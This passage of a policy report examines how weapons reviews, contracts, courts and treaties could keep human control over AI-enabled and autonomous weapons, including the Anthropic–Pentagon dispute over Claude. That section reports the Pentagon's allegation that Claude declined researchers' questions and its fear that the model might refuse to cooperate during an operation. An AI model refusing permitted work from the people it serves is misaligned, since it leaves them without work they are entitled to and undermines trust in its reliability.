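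The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This reply describes current practice, so it doesn't contradict the chapter's doctrine for the future, but it also offers no assurance about what the next directive will permit. If people only monitor what AI initiates, human control will depend largely on whether that directive gives them enough time and information to stop it.

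### Policy or law

The flexibility of "appropriate" is useful because the standard can differ between a ship's gun with a minute to react and a drone with six hours. It also helps the policy keep up with technology. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be out of date after six months, and Horowitz said that his office had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology. Horowitz was not very worried about a revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He has an interest in defending his own work, but his point is sensible, since no commander wants a drone that attacks her own side. It is less reassuring about civilians such as farmers, because the army does not lose equipment when a weapon kills them by mistake.

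An annual review could also make the rules stricter after a bad accident, and much faster than a treaty could.

Critics object that the department writes the standard, applies it in secret and can change it without a vote. A deputy secretary signed the 2023 directive, and a successor can replace it. The officials who decide what is appropriate also work for a secretary who has made speed a priority. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons.

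The arguments for flexibility are strongest on how much human judgment a weapon needs and much weaker on procedure. A law could require two reviews, independent testing, retesting after changes and prompt notice to Congress of every waiver, and none of these requirements would go out of date when a new model appeared. Officials could still decide that a ship's gun needs less human judgment than a drone.

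According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would extend the phrase to software that the directive seems to leave out. The bill doesn't define the phrase either. Horowitz is confident in the military, but he thinks Congress could make a difference by passing a law on the human role in decisions to use force.

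Another provision of the Senate bill might make testing less independent. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the bill would authorise a robotics command with its own operational test authority. The testers would then answer to a commander whose job is to get robots into service.

None of this is law yet. In mid-November 2026 Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections and take over on 3 January 2027. If the present Congress does not finish the bill before then, the new one will have to start again.

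## Who can enforce a weapons review

The American directive is a policy that a deputy secretary can replace. Article 36 is binding law for the parties to Additional Protocol I, but it does not set up an inspection body, require governments to publish their reviews or penalize violations. A government that wants the farmland drone appoints the reviewers, decides what evidence they receive and keeps their report. If it skips the review, other governments will probably never find out.

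The group Article 36 noted in 2016 that no international body checks compliance and that states have no agreed standard for conducting a review. Some states publicly describe their procedures, but hardly any describe the result of a review.

### How many states hold reviews

The best public count of states that review weapons is still Jevglevskaja's figure of at least twenty. Nine had confirmed to the ICRC by 2006 that they had a review procedure: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. She added Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland after interviewing their responsible officials. She counted the other seven based on their statements in diplomatic talks. Argentina, Denmark and Mexico indicated in CCW talks on unexploded munitions that they respect Article 36. Russia, Italy and Finland said the same in the talks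 on autonomous weapons, where Israel described its approach in 2016.

The figure may be too high, because a government can tell diplomats that it respects Article 36 without employing anyone to review weapons. It may also be too low, because it leaves out any state that keeps its procedure secret. Other estimates are similar. Some experts assumed fifteen to twenty states, the group Article 36 wrote of fewer than thirty, and SIPRI (2017) knew of "only a very limited number" with a formal mechanism. Ukraine might be added to the count. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) write in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that products funded or sold through Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, though little is known about how it works.

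Eighteen of Jevglevskaja's twenty states are parties to the Protocol, and they make up about a tenth of its parties. The share of new weapons that are reviewed is probably larger, since the twenty include most of the big arms exporters, though not China. But many importing states may rely only on the exporter's review, which Lawand's guide does not accept.

Jevglevskaja attended the Geneva talks in March 2019. She writes that delegates cited Article 36 so often that a newcomer might have thought most of their states applied it conscientiously.

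### Whether a review has ever stopped a weapon

There seems to be no public record of a review that stopped or changed an autonomous weapon, and the group Article 36 found none for problematic weapons in general. This is weak evidence that reviews never work, because a ministry that drops a design on legal advice has nothing to announce, and a change made at a lawyer's request may look like ordinary engineering. The ICRC has recommended that states consider telling others when a weapon fails a review, but Article 36 saw no sign that any had done so. Defenders of reviews therefore can't point to a success either.

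In one opinion that did become public, the US Army's lawyers concluded in 1988 that soldiers could lawfully use lasers against people, although the beam might blind them. The lawyers compared this injury with those caused by other battlefield weapons and did not find the suffering unnecessary. In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban does not necessarily mean that the lawyers misread the law as it stood in 1988, because they had applied a vague rule and other governments wanted a stricter one.

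### Claims against the state

A state that skips a required review breaches the Protocol, and another party may demand that it comply. If its drone unlawfully kills a farmer, the state may also owe compensation under Article 91 of the Protocol. That compensation is for the unlawful strike, so the claimant does not have to prove that the state skipped the review, and the state cannot defend itself by showing that it did one. The prospect of paying compensation therefore encourages weapons reviews only indirectly, by giving states a reason to avoid unlawful strikes.

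The claimant also needs a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2005 it found that Uganda had violated humanitarian law in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in compensation. Such claims can therefore succeed, but slowly, and none seems to have depended on a weapons review. The Protocol also provides for a fact-finding commission, which could investigate how an army tested a drone. The commission also needs the states' consent, and states have hardly used it.

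### Prosecuting the people involved

Failing to review a weapon is not on the International Criminal Court's list of war crimes. A prosecutor must link a particular person to an unlawful attack and prove what that person knew or intended. An officer who launched the farmland drone against tanks, for example, did not intend to hit a tractor.

Command responsibility makes a superior answerable for subordinates' crimes that she knew about, or had reason to know about, and did not try to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits the drone poorly because software cannot commit a crime, and if the operator committed none, the commander has none to answer for.

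A review can help a prosecutor prove what a commander knew. If the reviewers wrote that the drone would attack combine harvesters, and a commander who had read their report ordered flights over wheat fields in August, the report is evidence that she knew of the danger. Unfortunately, this also makes officers harder to convict if their army never tests its drones.

Military discipline is a more practical way to enforce a weapons review than prosecution for war crimes. If the conditions of approval are part of an officer's orders, she disobeys an order when she launches the weapon outside the permitted area, and a court martial can punish her without proving a war crime. This works only if the army wants its officers to follow those conditions.

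An article on The Cove describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software recommends. Her legal officer has thirty seconds to advise her. She neither built nor reviewed the software and cannot fully audit it, but she is answerable under Australian law. The article finds no published Australian standard for what she should do. It suggests that the unit record after each such strike which model made the recommendation, its confidence level and any doubts about its training data. Those records would also help anyone who later had to decide whether she acted lawfully.

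### Courts, parliaments and military lawyers

National courts are more willing to order a government to carry out an assessment than to carry it out themselves. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia, because they had not tried to assess whether earlier air strikes in Yemen broke humanitarian law. The ministers then made the assessment, described the possible violations as isolated incidents and resumed licensing in 2020. If a court ordered a missing weapons review, the government might likewise complete it and go ahead with deployment. The campaigners in the Saudi case could also rely on Britain's published licensing criteria, which required ministers to consider the risk of violations. Someone challenging an AI weapon might have no such domestic rule to rely on, because the duty to review new weapons comes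 from a treaty, and British judges don't normally enforce a treaty that Parliament has not written into domestic law.

American judges are even more reluctant. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan. The owners sued, but in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide their claim because it considered the decision to attack a political question.

Parliaments can refuse to pay for a weapon, and a committee with security clearance can ask to see the weapon's legal review in private. Such a request is probably the best existing way to get an outsider to read a review. But committee members have to know that the weapon exists, and few of them have the training to judge its test results.

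Military lawyers know about the weapon from the start, but they work for the institution that wants it. American law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent advice of the armed services' top lawyers, but it does not guarantee those lawyers their jobs. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders. Reviewers could reasonably conclude that an unwelcome opinion might end their careers. Fixed terms would help, as would requiring ministers to tell a parliamentary committee when they override a finding of illegality.

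### What a buyer can put in a contract

A defence ministry has considerable power over a supplier before paying it. Goussac and Boulanin, drawing on policy documents, interviews and a closed workshop, argue that states should use this power to carry out their legal duties and their promises about responsible AI. They say a ministry should question whether it needs AI for the task, be able to test the supplier's claims independently, and settle who is responsible for each decision. It should also turn its principles into testable requirements before inviting bids.

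The contract could allow the drone at most one wrong flag per 1,000 civilian vehicles on farmland, in trials that the manufacturer does not run. It could also require notice of every software change and give reviewers access to the training pictures. If the drone failed, the ministry could refuse delivery or withhold payment without anyone having to publish a secret or wait for a court.

It is hard to know whether any state does this well. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how governments apply their commitments when they speed up procurement.

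- In the United States, a 2022 plan called for standard contract terms on independent testing, monitoring and repairs. The following year the Pentagon set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and public documents do not explain how the two fit together.
- Britain limits digital projects to three years under its 2024 procurement model, which does not explicitly address responsible AI. In November 2025 it began a pilot that compares AI models on the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, robustness and security.
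- In Ukraine, combat units can choose from over 1,000 products on an online market. Any legal check has to happen before a product is listed, because a unit at the front is unlikely to repeat it.

The main weakness is that the ministry can waive its own terms. An army that badly wants the drone can accept one that failed the trials, and the farmers under its flight path are not parties to the contract. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test methods. A parliament could then check a purchase against those expectations.

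### Pressure from allies

An ally can refuse to buy a weapon, host it or fight alongside it. Refusal tends to work best when the ally has something the other state needs. When the United States decided in 2023 to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, Britain and Canada restated their opposition to the weapons, which a treaty forbids them to use, but the shipments went ahead.

With targeting software, the pressure may instead come from the partner that supplies the tool. According to the article on The Cove, in practice Australian commanders working with partners follow whichever standard the partner has built into its tool. A smaller ally could make its participation conditional on test results, or at least on knowing which version of the model is running. It has the most influence before its forces deploy, and very little once the software has made a recommendation.

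### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit what the buyer does. The dispute that led the Pentagon to phase out Claude was over Anthropic's prohibitions on the department using the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded that the company remove both prohibitions by 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that he threatened to stop using Claude and penalise the company further under national security powers if it refused.

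Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). In its statement, Anthropic argued that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and said that the department had not accepted its offer of joint research on reliability. In a later statement, Anthropic accepted that operational decisions belong to the military and described its two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use.

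The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". It argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. In court, it also cited an agency where Claude had declined to help with researchers' questions, and Anthropic's claim that one possible operation would break its terms of use. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) explains that the department feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Both sides therefore called Claude unreliable, Anthropic because it might attack the wrong target and the Pentagon because it might refuse to help.

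On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two statutes. A federal judge in California ruled in August that one of the bans was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called that ruling a victory for the president and the Pentagon. Steptoe attributes the different outcomes to the statutes, because the first required a bad motive, while under the second a reasonable concern about the product was enough.

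After the appeals court split two to one, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the administration replied that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

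The litigation is about the government's power to exclude a supplier, so it is unlikely to settle whether a language model may lawfully control a weapon. The Pentagon's own lawyers decide what is lawful, so the phrase "any lawful purpose" adds no limit beyond their review. Anthropic's prohibition on fully autonomous weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved. But it left many other uses open, such as staff using a model to rank targets for an officer.

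The prohibition had a limited effect as a way of enforcing human control. Anthropic kept its rule and lost the Pentagon as a customer, and within about two months the Pentagon had agreements with seven other suppliers. One company's refusal can delay an army and increase its spending. Suppliers would need to take a common position to do more, and that would raise an objection the Pentagon has already made in a milder form, that nobody elected these companies. The companies can also drop their limits whenever they like, as a government can drop a policy.

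### Whether better reviews would be enough

Britain told the CCW in 2015 that Article 36 provides a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". A group also called Article 36 quotes this statement and disagrees with it. Governments that resist a treaty generally argue that existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and that each state should apply it to its own systems. A reviewer can examine a particular drone and set conditions for its use in a particular place, whereas treaty negotiators have to agree on definitions years in advance. Several states therefore proposed in 2015 that governments compare their review procedures, work out best practices and help others develop the expertise to conduct reviews.

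The group Article 36 supports better reviews but thinks they cannot replace new rules. A review usually covers one purchase, while the group worries about a gradual loss of human control across many systems, each of which may look acceptable by itself. Engineers may have worked on a weapon for years before anyone reviews it, and the group objects to treating its arrival as inevitable. It also points out that states set up the CCW because they found the Protocol's general rules too broad for some weapons. Sending the problem back to national reviewers would defeat that purpose.

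Human Rights Watch wants an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. In a statement on the draft elements, it noted that they included a duty to preserve control but did not clearly forbid weapons without it. In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the GGE, Stop Killer Robots doubts that test results are strong evidence of how complex systems will behave, because realistic simulations can indicate this only for simpler, deterministic ones. This is slightly overstated, because testers can estimate how often a frozen model makes mistakes in simulated conditions, although the estimate may not hold elsewhere.

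The case of blinding lasers supports the campaigners' main point. In 1988 reviewers had to decide for themselves how much suffering was unnecessary, but since 1995 they have mostly had to establish whether a laser is designed to blind. A rule on human control would be harder to write, and somebody would still have to test each drone against it, so a treaty would also need good reviews. Those who think reviews are enough would have to show that most states making these weapons review them and reach similar results, but too little has been published for anyone to show this.

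### "In addition to their legal obligations"

Part of the argument in Geneva was about the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations". The opening line of Box IV, the fourth part of the GGE's draft, used it to describe measures for states to take, such as weapons reviews, testing and steps against bias.

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots both asked for the phrase to be deleted. A weapons review is a legal obligation for the parties to Additional Protocol I, so calling it an addition makes it look voluntary. A ministry short of time could cite the line to argue that it had promised only good practice. The two organisations also wanted every measure in Box IV to become binding if states turned the draft into a treaty, and Human Rights Watch objected to explicitly giving this part less weight than the rest.

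A more innocent explanation for the phrase is that the drafters needed wording that could be signed by CCW parties that are outside the Protocol and do not accept a duty to review weapons. But the drafters could have protected both those states and the Protocol's parties by writing that the measures do not affect existing obligations. The experts who now have two years to develop an instrument will face the same problem.

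### What a treaty could add

A treaty could make reviews compulsory for every state that joined it and open part of the process to others. The table lists four possible duties.

| Duty | What would change | How a state could still evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Review every new autonomous weapon | States outside Additional Protocol I would owe the duty too, if they joined | Hold a superficial review |
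| Publish the procedure | Others could see who reviews weapons, when, and who appoints the reviewers | Publish a good procedure and ignore it |
| Use shared test standards | Results from different countries would be comparable | Test on easy terrain, or count repeated passes as separate trials |
| Notify others of results | Others would know which weapons had passed, and perhaps on what conditions | Describe the weapon as outside the treaty |

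Shared test standards would probably improve the reviews most. Even without agreeing on a maximum error rate, states could agree that testers should report results by vehicle type, keep some regions out of the training data and disclose failed trials. Publishing procedures is the easiest step. Denmark, for example, released its regulation in 2018.

The group Article 36 and Harvard's human rights clinic also looked at how Britain and the European Union regulate medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and less-lethal police weapons. Those systems suggest that independent bodies should enforce the rules, that new evidence of harm should automatically trigger another review, and that a specific politician should be accountable for the result.

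Foreign inspections would be harder to arrange. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can visit a factory and take samples. But an inspector who examined the farmland drone would learn little about a model that engineers installed the next day. She could compare hashes before each launch only if the army gave her physical access to its drones in wartime, which no army is likely to do.

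### How much has to stay secret

Armies have good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. If the enemy learned from the report on the drone that it misses tanks covered with tyres, they would cover their tanks with tyres. They would also park in villages if they knew that officers may not launch within 500 metres of one. Error rates for each type of vehicle would help them design decoys. The training data may also belong to a manufacturer that wants to keep it from competitors.

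These reasons do not apply equally to everything in the file. An enemy gains almost nothing from knowing that a review took place, which office conducted it, which areas of law it covered and whether an independent tester ran the trials. A government could publish these facts for each type of weapon it has announced, and give the full report to a cleared parliamentary committee or an inspector. If even the weapon's existence is secret, the committee could still receive the report.

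A ministry could also publish a hash of each review report, a short code computed from the file, on the day it approves a weapon. If the weapon later killed a civilian, an inspector could use the hash to check that the report the ministry handed over had not changed since the approval. The hash would not disclose the report's contents or prove that the reviewers had done their work well.
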